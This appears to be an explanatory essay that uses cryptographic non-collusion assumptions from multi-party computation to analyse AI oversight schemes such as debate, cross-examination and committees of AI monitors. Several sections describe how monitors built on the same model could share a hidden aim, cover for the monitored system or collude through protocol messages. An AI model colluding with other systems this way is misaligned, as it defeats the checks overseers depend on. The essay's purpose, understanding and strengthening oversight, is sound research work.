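# What cryptographic non-collusion assumptions teach about oversight schemes using multiple AI systems

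## AI overseers and secure multi-party computation

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Several proposed methods hand part of the checking to other AI systems, which argue against each other, review each other's work or vote on it. All of these methods assume in some form that the systems will not work together against the person who relies on them. Cryptographers have used such assumptions since the 1980s, both for secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other, and for multi-prover proofs, in which a weak verifier questions several powerful but untrusted provers. They usually call the assumption "non-collusion", but the term covers conditions that have little in common.

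### Why people want AI systems to check AI systems

Developers train current models partly on human feedback, in which people rate the models' answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) consider the limits of this method in *AI safety via debate*. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. For harder tasks, a person cannot tell a good result from a bad one even with an explanation, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle.

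In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then earns as much for a plausible mistake as for a correct answer, and more per hour. Even a judge with the right expertise may be unable to check everything. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) take the case of a language model that drafts laws or contracts. A lawyer could check any single clause, and every clause needs checking because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. But nobody can afford to have an expert read an entire contract for one training label.

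A second AI system might help in both cases, because a person can often confirm a flaw that someone else has found. But the reported flaw may itself be wrong or misleading, so someone has to check the second system's report too. These ideas remain mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

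### Debate, cross-examination, monitors and committees

Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each debater has a reason to point out problems with the other's answer. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. Results so far are mixed, at least when the judge is an AI model, as seen in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*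 (2026) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to debate because, when they ran debates between people, the dishonest debater kept escaping by using vague wording and later claiming to have meant whatever was convenient. Cross-examination lets a debater question copies of the opponent, each taken from the moment of the disputed statement and unable to communicate with the others. A liar must then either settle every detail of the story beforehand, which gives the honest debater a fixed account to challenge, or let the copies improvise and contradict one another. People can only approximate this game, but it is easy to set up with a language model because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, one can run the model several times or query it again with the earlier messages removed.

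An AI monitor reviews another system's outputs or actions and flags problems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the common setup, in which a weaker judge that people trust oversees a powerful model that they do not. However, the strong model may do things that the weak monitor fails to understand. A second copy of the strong model would understand more, but people would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the model it monitors.

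A committee of monitors combines several verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Suppose each of three monitors misses one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8 percent of harmful actions. If all three miss the same actions, the committee still misses 10 percent, no better than a single monitor. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, note that the classical guarantees for voting depend on independent errors, while language models often make mistakes on the same cases.

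### Computing an average salary without revealing it

Suppose three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Carla, want to know their average salary, but none of them wants to tell the others their own. *Polynomials and Cryptography* (2025), a set of Princeton lecture notes, introduces MPC with a problem of this kind. Escudero's *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (2022) mentions a real case, a Boston study that compared men's and women's pay across companies unwilling to hand over their payrolls.

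Each participant is called a party, and the protocol is the set of rules for what each party computes and sends at each step. Here the parties use additive shares, meaning that each party splits a salary into three numbers that add up to it. To make the shares uninformative, they do all sums on a counter that runs from 0 to 999 and then restarts at 0, so only the last three digits of a total matter.

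Say that Ana earns 48, Ben 61 and Carla 80, in thousands of dollars. Ana picks two shares at random, 713 and 402. Her third share has to be 933, because 713 + 402 + 933 = 2048, which the counter shows as 48. She keeps the first share, sends the second to Ben and the third to Carla. Ben and Carla do the same with their salaries.

| | Held by Ana | Held by Ben | Held by Carla | Row total on the counter |
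|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of Ana's salary | 713 | 402 | 933 | 48 |
| Shares of Ben's salary | 250 | 866 | 945 | 61 |
| Shares of Carla's salary | 539 | 127 | 414 | 80 |
| Sum that each party announces | 502 | 395 | 292 | 189 |

Each party adds up the column of shares it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 1189, which is 189 on the counter, and dividing by three gives the average, 63. This is correct because adding the nine shares by column gives the same total as adding them by row.

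Suppose Ana and Ben pool what they hold. Before the announcements, they have two of Carla's shares, 539 and 127, which add up to 666. They learn nothing about her salary from this, because each salary on the counter fits exactly one value of the missing share, and all those values are equally likely. For example, she earns 80 if the missing share is 414 and 100 if it is 434.

After the announcements, they can subtract their own salaries, 48 and 61, from the total of 189 and learn that hers is 80. The leak comes from the output rather than the shares, since anyone who knows the average of three numbers and two of the numbers can work out the third. Lindell (2021) writes in *Secure Multiparty Computation* that MPC "secures the process, but not the output". Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, study how much an output reveals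 when it is an average salary. If the group had a fourth colleague, two who pooled their information would learn only the other two's combined salary.

### Security as a comparison with a trusted referee

So two colluders can learn Carla's salary from a protocol that cryptographers would still call secure. Their definition of security relies on a few terms. A corrupt party is a participant controlled by an adversary; the remaining parties are honest. A semi-honest corrupt party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. A malicious one may do anything, including sending false messages or none.

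Defining security as a list of requirements, such as private inputs and correct results, is unreliable because nobody can be sure the list is complete. *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction* (Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen, 2009) illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction. A cheat could alter a copy of a rival's encrypted bid to make it a euro higher, without ever learning the amount. The protocol would meet both requirements, since the rival's bid stays private and the highest bid wins, but the auction would be worthless.

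Cryptographers therefore compare the protocol with an ideal world that has a referee whom nobody can corrupt. Every party privately sends the referee an input, the referee computes the result, and each party receives only its output. A protocol is secure if an adversary who attacks it can learn and do no more than one who corrupts the same parties in the ideal world.

For semi-honest parties the comparison is short enough to write out. Let $C$ be the set of corrupt parties, and let party $i$ have input $x_i$ and output $y_i$. In the ideal world the corrupt parties see

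$$\text{ideal}_C = \{(i, x_i, y_i)\}_{i \in C}.$$

In the real protocol they also have their random choices $r_i$ and their messages $m_i$:

$$\text{real}_C = \{(i, x_i, y_i, r_i, m_i)\}_{i \in C}.$$

The protocol is perfectly secure against $C$ if some efficient algorithm, the simulator, can turn $\text{ideal}_C$ into a fake transcript with exactly the same probability distribution as $\text{real}_C$. The corrupt parties then learn nothing from the messages beyond $\text{ideal}_C$, because they could have used it to make up such messages themselves.

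The salary protocol passes this test when Ana and Ben are corrupt and semi-honest. The simulator knows 48, 61 and the total of 189. It splits Ana's and Ben's salaries into random shares as the rules require, draws two random numbers to stand for the shares Carla sent, and calculates which announcement by Carla would bring the total to 189. The result looks exactly like a real run. Ana and Ben learn Carla's salary, but they would have learned it from the referee as well.

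The same protocol fails against a malicious party. Carla can wait until she has heard 502 and 395, work out the true total, and then announce whatever number produces the average she wants. The referee would have made her submit her salary before she knew anything. But she could still lie to the referee about her salary, so, as Lindell points out, the definition doesn't protect against false inputs.

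The choice of $C$ specifies who colludes. Suppose Dan, who earns 67, joins the other three in a protocol that takes less work. Ana adds a secret random number, say 700, to her salary and passes 748 to Ben. Ben adds his 61 and passes 809 to Carla, Carla passes 889 to Dan, and Dan returns 956 to Ana. She subtracts her 700 and announces the total, 256. No single semi-honest party learns anything beyond that total. But Ben knows the number Carla received and Dan knows the number she passed on, so together they can subtract to find her salary, 80. From the referee they would have learned only that Ana and Carla earn 128 between them. The protocol is secure when $C$ contains one person but not when it contains Ben and Dan, so anyone who uses it has to assume those two will not collude.

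In the usual definition, all the corrupt parties (the set $C$) collude without limit. A single adversary controls them and sees everything they see. Cramer and colleagues concede that this may look overly pessimistic when several people cheat independently, but coordinated cheating is the worst case for the honest parties, so a protocol that is secure against it is also secure against less coordinated cheating.

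### Five conditions called non-collusion

People use "non-collusion" to mean any of five conditions, and a promise that Ben and Dan will not talk is only one of them. One condition can hold without another. For example, debaters may have opposed interests even though they read every word their opponent writes, and two copies of a model may give the same wrong answer even though they run in separate sessions and cannot communicate. The oversight schemes divide among the five conditions as follows.

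- Few corrupt parties. The corrupt parties may collude as closely as they like, provided there are not too many of them, and a committee of monitors leans on this condition when it trusts a majority vote although some members may be working against it.
- Corrupt parties that do not cooperate. Any number of parties may cheat, but each cheats alone, and this is what an AI monitor needs when people trust it no more than the model it watches: it may have aims of its own so long as it does not cover for the other system.
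- Parties that cannot communicate. They may share a goal and may even have agreed on a strategy beforehand, but they cannot confer once the questions begin, which is the condition that cross-examination places on the copies of a debater.
- Parties with opposed interests. They are free to communicate, but whatever one gains the other loses, and debate relies on this to give each side a reason to expose the other's false statements.
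- Parties whose errors are independent. Nobody has to intend anything for this condition to fail, and a committee of monitors leans on it whenever it counts a second or third verdict as additional evidence.

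## How many corrupt parties a protocol can withstand

The corruption threshold of a protocol is the largest number $t$ of its $n$ parties that can be corrupt while its guarantee still holds. The additive shares in the salary example have a threshold of two out of three if the corrupt parties are semi-honest, while the running total that four colleagues passed along has a threshold of only one. The definition assumes that a single adversary controls all the corrupt parties, so a threshold of two covers any two parties that collude, even if the others don't know which two they are.

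Cramer and colleagues also distinguish adversaries by when they choose which parties to corrupt. A static adversary chooses before the protocol starts, like participants who form a cartel beforehand. An adaptive adversary chooses during the run, using what it has learned so far, as a hacker might, but it can still corrupt at most $t$ parties in total.

### Sharing a secret among five people

Most of the protocols in this section build on the method of splitting a secret introduced in *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). The paper starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist needs 252 keys.

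Shamir's method replaces the locks with a curve. In the simplest case it is a straight line, which two points determine and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and all sums run on a counter that goes from 0 to 10 and then restarts at 0. Whoever knows the secret picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}.$$

Ana receives $f(1) = 10$, Ben $f(2) = 2$, Carla $f(3) = 5$, Dan $f(4) = 8$ and Emma $f(5) = 0$. The secret is $f(0)$, which nobody receives.

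Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share, 10. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. Each secret fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all eleven remain equally likely. Once she sees Ben's share, 2, she can work out the secret. Going from 10 to 2 is a rise of 3 on the counter (0, 1, 2), so the slope is 3, and one step back from her own share is 7. Any other pair can do the same. Carla's 5 and Emma's 0 are two steps apart with a rise of 6, which again gives a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

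A higher threshold uses a polynomial of degree $t$, with $t$ random coefficients, instead of a line. Any $t+1$ shares are then enough to recover the secret, but any $t$ shares reveal nothing about it.

### Why semi-honest parties must be fewer than half

The parties can also compute with secrets that none of them knows. Suppose they share a second secret, 2, with the line $2 + x$.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Emma | Secret on the counter |
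|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Shares of 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Sums of the two shares | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Products of the two shares | 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

To add the secrets, each person privately adds their two shares. The sums lie on the line $9 + 4x$, so they are shares of 9. If each person multiplies their shares instead, the products encode the right answer, since 7 times 2 is 14, which the counter shows as 3. Multiplication is harder, though, because multiplying two lines gives a parabola, here $3 + 2x + 3x^2$, which takes three points to determine instead of two. Each further multiplication would raise the degree again, until the five people no longer held enough points.

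The parties fix this by bringing the degree back down after each multiplication. For any parabola, three times the first share minus three times the second plus the third gives the value at zero, and in the example $3 \cdot 8 - 3 \cdot 8 + 3 = 3$. So Ana, Ben and Carla each split their product into five new shares using a fresh random line, and each of the five parties multiplies the three pieces they receive by 3, −3 and 1 and adds the results. The five then hold shares of 3 on a line, and nobody has seen the 3. Anything a computer can calculate can be expressed as additions and multiplications, so the parties can carry out a whole computation this way.

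In general the product has degree $2t$ and needs $2t+1$ points, so the number of parties $n$ must be at least $2t+1$, which is equivalent to $t < n/2$. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, proved that under this condition semi-honest parties can compute any function privately, however much computing power the corrupt ones have. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached essentially the same results that year.

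No protocol can get past this limit, as a case with two people shows. Ana and Ben each decide privately whether they want to found a company together, and they want to learn only whether both said yes. If Ana said no, the result is no whatever Ben said, so she should learn nothing about his answer. Cramer and colleagues prove that no protocol can do this by examining the possible conversations between the two.

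Any conversation that can occur when both said no must also be possible when Ana said yes and Ben said no. Otherwise Ben could sometimes rule out that Ana said yes, which he is not supposed to learn after saying no himself. A conversation that can occur when Ana said no and Ben said yes ends with the result no. Ana could not have had that conversation after saying yes, because two yeses would then have produced a no. So after saying no, Ana can learn Ben's answer by checking whether she could have had the same conversation after saying yes. Ben said no if she could have, and yes if she could not.

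The same argument applies to larger groups. If ten parties had a protocol that withstood five corrupt ones, Ana could play five of the parties and Ben the other five, and they would have the two-person protocol that cannot exist. The limit doesn't apply in two cases. First, some functions, such as sums, don't need multiplication, which is why the salary protocol can have a higher threshold. Second, Ana's check may take too long to carry out. If the parties have limited computing power and certain mathematical problems are hard, semi-honest parties can compute any function privately however many of them collude.

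### Why malicious parties must be fewer than a third

A malicious party can also announce a false share. Suppose Dan reports 1 instead of 8. The line $7 + 3x$ still passes through the other four points. Any other line meets this one at most once, so it can pass through at most two of the announced points, one honest share and Dan's false one. Since only $7 + 3x$ fits four points, everyone can recover the right secret and see that Dan lied.

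This fails with three people. Ana and Ben hold 10 and 2, and Carla reports 6 instead of 5. No line goes through all three points, and each pair gives a different secret (7 for Ana and Ben, 1 for Ana and Carla, 5 for Ben and Carla), so nobody can tell from the points alone who lied.

In general, if $t$ of $n$ shares are false, the true polynomial fits the other $n - t$. A wrong polynomial can fit up to $2t$ shares, because it can agree with the true one at up to $t$ points and also fit the $t$ false shares. The true polynomial is guaranteed to fit the most shares only if $n - t > 2t$, or $t < n/3$. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that any function can be computed securely below this limit and that some functions cannot be at or above it. Their full protocol needs further checks because a malicious party may also hand out shares that don't lie on a single polynomial.

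Part of the difficulty is that a malicious party can tell different people different things. If Carla sends Ana one message and Ben another, and Ana and Ben compare them, Ana can't tell whether Carla or Ben is lying to her. A broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everybody, removes this problem. Cramer and colleagues credit Rabin and Ben-Or with showing that such a channel raises the limit for malicious parties to $t < n/2$, if the protocol may fail with negligible probability. Each share carries a tag that its holder can't forge except by luck. The honest parties can then discard false shares instead of outnumbering them, and they need only $t+1$ genuine ones.

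### When half or more are malicious

*Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) instead assumes limited computing power. Each party proves that its messages follow the rules without revealing the secrets behind them, so a malicious party can do little except follow the protocol or visibly break it. The theorem also assumes that a majority of the parties are honest.

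Related protocols keep part of the guarantee even when all but one of the parties are malicious. As *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (Goldwasser and Lindell, 2005) explains, inputs stay private, any results people receive are correct, and corrupt parties can't base their inputs on those of others. But a corrupt party can abort the protocol, even after seeing its own result, so that honest parties receive nothing. Carla could do this in the salary protocol by withholding her announcement.

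A protocol that lets a corrupt party quit after seeing the result lacks fairness, the requirement that corrupt parties get their output only if honest ones do. Cleve studied this problem in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, using about the simplest task there is, a fair coin toss between two parties at a distance. In one such protocol, Ana and Ben each send the other a random bit in a sealed envelope that only the sender can open. They then open the envelopes, and the coin is heads if the bits match. One of them has to go first. If Ana does, Ben knows the result before she does, and if he wants heads and sees tails, he can claim that his connection failed. Ana still needs a result, so she tosses a coin of her own, and Ben gets heads three times in four.

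Adding rounds to a coin-tossing protocol reduces the advantage a party can gain by quitting early, but can't remove it. With two parties, neither knows anything about the coin at the start and both know it at the end, so at some point one must know more than the other. Beimel, Omri and Orlov, in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, give Cleve's bound for many parties, which says that if at least half can be malicious, they can bias the coin by an amount on the order of $1/r$ in any $r$-round protocol. An honest majority prevents this because the remaining parties hold enough shares to finish without anyone who quits.

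| Corrupt parties | Conditions | Highest threshold | Out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | Private channels, unlimited computing power | below n/2 | 2 |
| Malicious | Private channels, unlimited computing power, no errors | below n/3 | 1 |
| Malicious | As above, with broadcast and a negligible chance of error | below n/2 | 2 |
| Malicious | Broadcast, limited computing power, protocol may abort | below n | 4 |

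An overseer who wants several AI monitors to clear an action may be able to tolerate an abort, because they can treat a monitor's failure to respond as a reason not to go ahead. But a single corrupt monitor can then stop all work.

A protocol that guarantees results when most parties are honest can fail completely if most are corrupt. Suppose five parties use Shamir's shares with a threshold of two. Any three shares recover a secret, so three honest parties can finish if the other two disappear. But three corrupt parties can also open every input and every intermediate result, whereas two would learn nothing beyond the output. With additive shares, four colluders out of five still can't open the fifth party's input, but any one of the five can prevent a result.

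### Listing who may be corrupt together

A threshold treats every pair of parties as equally likely to be corrupt. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, mention the common criticism that server break-ins may not be independent, because servers with identical software or the same administrators can fall to the same attack. Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz (2002), in *Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services*, go further, calling the threshold model "appropriate for independent failures, but not for maliciously induced faults".

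Hirt and Maurer replaced the limit on the number of corrupt parties with an adversary structure, a list of the sets of parties that may be corrupt together. If a set is on the list, all its subsets are too, since an adversary who can corrupt three servers could corrupt only two of them. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, summarises the results as follows.

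- Semi-honest parties can compute every function securely if and only if no two sets on the list together cover all the parties.
- For malicious parties, no three sets may cover all the parties.
- For malicious parties with a broadcast channel and a negligible chance of error, it is again enough that no two sets do.

These conditions don't assume any limit on the adversary's computing power. If that power is limited, the two-set condition also suffices against malicious parties, according to *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation*.

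The old thresholds are special cases. If the list contains every set of $t$ parties, two sets can cover all $n$ parties exactly when $2t \geq n$, and three can exactly when $3t \geq n$. The argument for the two-set condition is also the same as before. If two sets cover everyone, Ana can play one set and Ben the rest, which would give the two would-be founders their impossible protocol.

A protocol can withstand far larger conspiracies if its assumptions list which sets of parties may be corrupt instead of only limiting their number. Cramer and colleagues imagine two groups of twenty people, whose members trust their own side and distrust the other. They assume that up to eighteen people from one group may cheat, or up to three from both groups combined. Any three of these sets include at most 18 + 18 + 3 = 39 of the forty people, so a secure protocol exists even against malicious parties.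 A threshold protocol would have to withstand every possible group of eighteen, which it cannot do because eighteen is more than a third of forty.

To build a protocol for a given list of sets of parties that might be corrupt, Fitzi and colleagues start from a four-party protocol by Ben-Or and colleagues that withstands one malicious party. They divide the list into four groups and replace each of the four parties with a smaller protocol that the real participants run together. Each smaller protocol leaves out a different group and withstands the sets in the other three. The set that is actually corrupt can therefore break only one smaller protocol, which the outer protocol can withstand. The smaller protocols have shorter lists and are built the same way. However, the work grows with the length of the list, and for some lists every possible protocol needs work exponential in the number of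 parties.

### Five monitors built on two models

Suppose a company uses five AI monitors to check another AI system's actions, three running on model A and two on model B. If each monitor counts as one party, a protocol can withstand two semi-honest corrupt parties, or two malicious ones if it has a broadcast channel. But a flaw in model A could corrupt three monitors at once, which would exceed that limit.

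But monitors that run on the same model share its flaws. If training gave model A a hidden aim, all three of its monitors have that aim, and even without one, related models tend to make the same mistakes. The realistic list of corruptible sets therefore has two main entries, {A1, A2, A3} and {B1, B2}. Together they cover all five monitors, so even the weakest of Hirt and Maurer's conditions fails and no general guarantee holds.

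The failure would occur even if the monitors had no private inputs to protect. Suppose honest monitors are never wrong and a trustworthy person collects all five verdicts. The A monitors call an action harmless and the B monitors call it harmful. Either model A is corrupt and the action is harmful, or model B is corrupt and the action is harmless. The five verdicts are consistent with both possibilities, so no rule for combining them can determine which is true. A majority vote would accept model A's verdict only because the company ran more copies of it. Cryptographic assumptions can keep the monitors' data private from one another, but they can't resolve this ambiguity.

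If the company knew that only model B could be corrupt, it wouldn't need a protocol. Fitzi and colleagues note in one of their proofs that a party in no corruptible set can act as the trusted referee. The difficulty is that either of two models could be corrupt, and the company doesn't know which to believe.

Suppose the monitors come from $k$ families, any one of which may be entirely corrupt. The two-set condition requires that no two families include all the monitors, so $k$ must be at least three. If the protocol needs the stricter condition that no three families include all the monitors, $k$ must be at least four. If two families may be corrupt at once, these minimums rise to five and seven.

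| | No two corruptible sets cover everyone | No three corruptible sets cover everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One corrupt family | 3 families | 4 families |
| Two corrupt families | 5 families | 7 families |

For most oversight schemes, the lower numbers seem to be the relevant ones. Four families are necessary when malicious monitors have to compute something together through private messages and no error is acceptable. A person who receives every verdict directly already has a single consistent record of which monitor gave which verdict. With three families, one of them corrupt, any verdict that two families agree on has the support of at least one honest family. The person should count families, though, not monitors. If a single monitor built on model C joins the five and agrees with the model B monitors, the monitors are tied three to three, but two of the three families agree.

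One monitor from each of four families is enough to run the four-party protocol and withstand a corrupt family. More copies of the same models would not strengthen that guarantee, though they may catch random errors. The two groups of twenty suggest one exception: two families can be enough if a few members of each are sure to stay honest when the rest do not. That assumption is hard to defend for copies of one model, unless their training or instructions differ in some way that matters.

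Listing families also involves a tradeoff, which *Multi-party computation* (Hirt, 2001) describes as tolerating some larger collusions in exchange for not tolerating some smaller ones. Suppose ten monitors consist of five from model A, two each from B and C, and one from D. If corrupt monitors can act maliciously and the protocol must never err, a threshold protocol can withstand the corruption of any three monitors. A protocol designed to withstand the corruption of any one family can withstand all five A monitors. But it can't also withstand C and D together, which are only three monitors, because three of the sets it would have to withstand (A, B, and C with D) would then cover all ten.

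The number of families needed also depends on the job. Malkhi and Reiter consider servers that store copies of data and are grouped into clusters, one of which may be faulty. Messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. A reader can be sure of getting the latest value only if no four corruptible sets cover all the servers, so there must be at least five clusters.

### Assuming the threshold and agreeing on the function

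All these theorems state what follows if at most $t$ parties are corrupt, or if the corrupt parties form one of the sets on a list. Some such condition is unavoidable because, as Cramer and colleagues point out, security can't be meaningfully defined when everyone is corrupt. But running the protocol doesn't test whether the condition holds. Fitzi and colleagues remark that people typically don't know which set was corrupt even after the protocol has finished. Semi-honest parties who pool their shares afterwards leave no trace in the protocol's messages.

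Protocol design can make it easier to keep the number of corrupt parties within a given threshold. Shamir suggests replacing the polynomial from time to time without changing the secret, so that shares stolen before a replacement cannot be combined with shares stolen after it. An attacker must then compromise $t+1$ parties between one replacement and the next. Whether a real attacker can do that still depends on people, software and incentives, and designers of real systems have sometimes misjudged it. For AI monitors, the corresponding question is which models belong to the same family. Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, or one may have learned from the other's outputs, and neither fact is visible in a protocol that lists them as separate parties.

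Another difference would remain even if somebody could establish the threshold. MPC computes what Cramer and colleagues call an "agreed function" of the parties' inputs, so everyone knows before the protocol starts what would count as the right result, such as the average salary or the highest bid. Correctness means that the output matches the function. The parties can also catch Dan's false share, because four honest shares determine the fifth.

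Some monitoring tasks are repeatable computations. If five monitors each run the same deterministic test on the same program, the honest ones must report the same result, and a monitor that reports something else is faulty. Cachin and colleagues describe a service that depends on this kind of computation, in which several servers issue digital certificates so that no single server needs to be trusted.

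Two honest monitors may disagree about whether a research plan is dangerous or an explanation is misleading, so disagreement doesn't identify a corrupt one, and two monitors that agree may both be wrong. The five monitors could use MPC to compute the majority of their verdicts, which would ensure that the votes were counted correctly, but the person in charge can count five votes without help. That person needs a way to know whether the verdicts are true, which MPC doesn't provide, because even the incorruptible referee would have accepted a false verdict as an input.

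## Corrupt parties that do not work together

When the four colleagues passed a running total along, Carla's salary leaked only if Ben and Dan compared the numbers before and after her turn. If both are curious but would never talk to each other, her salary stays secret. The standard definition can't express this because it puts all corrupt parties under a single adversary. *Universally Composable Security With Local Adversaries* (Canetti and Vald, 2012) calls such a model inadequate for any security property that restricts what separate adversaries share.

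In *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (2011), Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova wrote a definition for corrupt parties that don't cooperate. They had cloud computing in mind, where clients with private inputs rent a powerful server they don't trust. They expected law, cost or conflicting interests to keep the server from conspiring with a client.

### A separate adversary for each party

Kamara and colleagues start from the idea that a non-colluding adversary "avoids revealing any useful information to other parties". Information is useful if it helps the recipient learn more about honest parties' inputs than the protocol prescribes.

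Non-collusion assumptions replace the single adversary with independent ones. Each controls one party, sees only what that party sees, and shares no state with the others. A joint adversary can still control parties that might collude. Independence rules out messages before the protocol starts and after it ends, so Ben and Dan can't meet afterwards to compare numbers.

Independence is enough for non-collusion when the parties are semi-honest, because they send each other only what the protocol prescribes. *MORSE* (2024), a scheme that splits data between two semi-honest cloud servers, assumes that the servers disclose nothing to each other except what the protocol needs.

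The definition of security must also change. It normally requires one simulator for everything the corrupt parties see, but independent adversaries have separate simulators, which can't communicate either. Ana's record of the running total shows that she sent 748, and Ben's shows that he received it. Separate simulators would each make up a number, and the numbers would almost never match, even though nothing has leaked. Kamara and colleagues therefore require only that each adversary's view, together with the honest parties' outputs, can be simulated on its own.

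The running total passes this test even if all four colleagues are corrupt and semi-honest. Ben, Carla and Dan each receive a number that Ana's secret 700 makes random, and Ana receives only the total. But the guarantee holds only if they don't share their records, because the test doesn't consider what Ben's 809 and Dan's 889 reveal together.

### Colluding through the protocol's own messages

Independence is not enough to prevent collusion once parties may break the rules. Suppose Ben passes 0 to Carla instead of 809. She adds her salary and passes 80 to Dan, who can read her salary directly. The final total is wrong, but Ben and Dan have colluded without exchanging a message. Dan only has to know what Ben will do, and Kamara and colleagues note that such knowledge could be built into both adversaries from the start.

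Laud and Pankova (2016), in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties*, describe a similar attack on a published three-party protocol. One party generates an encryption key for another, who uses it to send an encrypted secret to the third. If the first party deliberately makes the key weak, the third can read the secret. The usual security definition misses this attack when the third party is honest, because it limits only what corrupt parties learn.

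Kamara and colleagues therefore add a condition on behaviour. Party $j$ is non-cooperative towards party $i$ if a simulator $V$ can fake their conversation from $i$'s output $y_i$ and whatever $i$ knew beforehand, $z_i$:

$$V(y_i, z_i) \approx \text{the messages between } i \text{ and } j, \text{ given that } i \text{ receives output } y_i.$$

Here $\approx$ means no efficient test can tell the two apart. So $j$ may break the protocol in any way, as long as $i$ could have generated on its own whatever $j$ gives it. A party is isolated if the same kind of simulator can fake its entire view, not just one conversation.

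Kamara and colleagues argue that a party is isolated whenever all the other adversaries are non-cooperative towards it. Their proof sketch replaces the real conversations with fake ones, one at a time, but the definition of non-cooperative is too weak to justify this step. Ben and Dan exchange no messages, so Ben counts as non-cooperative towards Dan, yet Dan learns Carla's salary from Carla's own message. Two adversaries' messages can also reveal something together that neither reveals alone. For example, the protocol might give Ana and Ben one additive share each of Carla's salary, and both might forward their shares to Dan. Each share is a random number that a simulator could have drawn, but the two add up to her salary, 80. Excluding such cases requires assuming isolation directly, for everything the party sees.

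### What the assumption buys

Protocols that rely on weaker assumptions about collusion are usually less efficient, and this stronger assumption allows a much more efficient one. Kamara and colleagues adapt a protocol by Feige, Kilian and Naor in which two clients, say Ana and Ben, use a server to compute a function of their inputs.

1. Ana and Ben agree on secret random numbers.
2. Ana uses them to build a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the computation in which random labels stand for the zeros and ones. She sends it to the server along with the labels for her own input.
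3. Ben uses the same random numbers to find the labels for his input and sends those to the server.
4. The server runs the computation on the labels without knowing what they stand for, and returns the labels of the result.
5. Ana and Ben each translate the result back.

Ben's work depends only on the length of his input and output, however large the computation is. Ana still has to build the circuit. They need slow public-key operations only to agree on the random numbers, which they do once.

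The protocol fails if Ana colludes with the server, because she knows what Ben's labels mean. Without the non-collusion assumption, Ana and the server would count as a single party, leaving an ordinary two-party protocol in which Ben does almost none of the work. The only way Kamara and colleagues knew to build such a protocol was with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data but was too slow for practical use at the time.

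Under this assumption, security is also meaningful when every party is corrupt, which is impossible with a single adversary. If three independent semi-honest adversaries each control one party, Ben's input is still hidden from Ana and the server.

Later work on outsourced computation adopted the definition. *Reuse It Or Lose It* (Mood, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) calls it standard for such protocols and stresses that assuming parties don't collude doesn't mean trusting them. The paper's protocol is designed to catch any party that cheats alone, but it has no defence if the party that builds the circuit sends the server the keys to decrypt it.

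### Does the assumption already contain the conclusion?

Security requires that an adversary learn nothing beyond its output, and non-cooperation requires that other adversaries' messages reveal nothing more to it than that. Assuming non-cooperation therefore seems to assume much of what the proof is meant to show. Kamara and colleagues warn that the assumption must not be "so strong as to imply the security of the protocol".

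Their reply is that the definition requires Ben's messages to be harmless to a semi-honest Dan. Requiring them to be harmless even to a malicious Dan, who tries every trick to extract information, would assume what the protocol is supposed to guarantee. The assumption would be too weak if it covered only an honest Dan, because an honest party's view can always be simulated. Under their definition, Ben won't volunteer secrets, but the protocol must still stop Dan from tricking him into revealing them.

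The proof for the garbled-circuit protocol shows that this reply answers only part of the objection. Kamara and colleagues prove that the protocol is secure when everyone is semi-honest, and also when the server is malicious and both clients are honest. From these results they derive security against a server that breaks the rules but is non-cooperative towards two semi-honest clients. To show that the clients learn nothing extra, they need a simulator for each client's view, which they take directly from the assumption that the clients are isolated. They therefore prove that a rule-breaking server can't read the inputs or pass off a false result, but only assume that it doesn't leak one client's data to the other.

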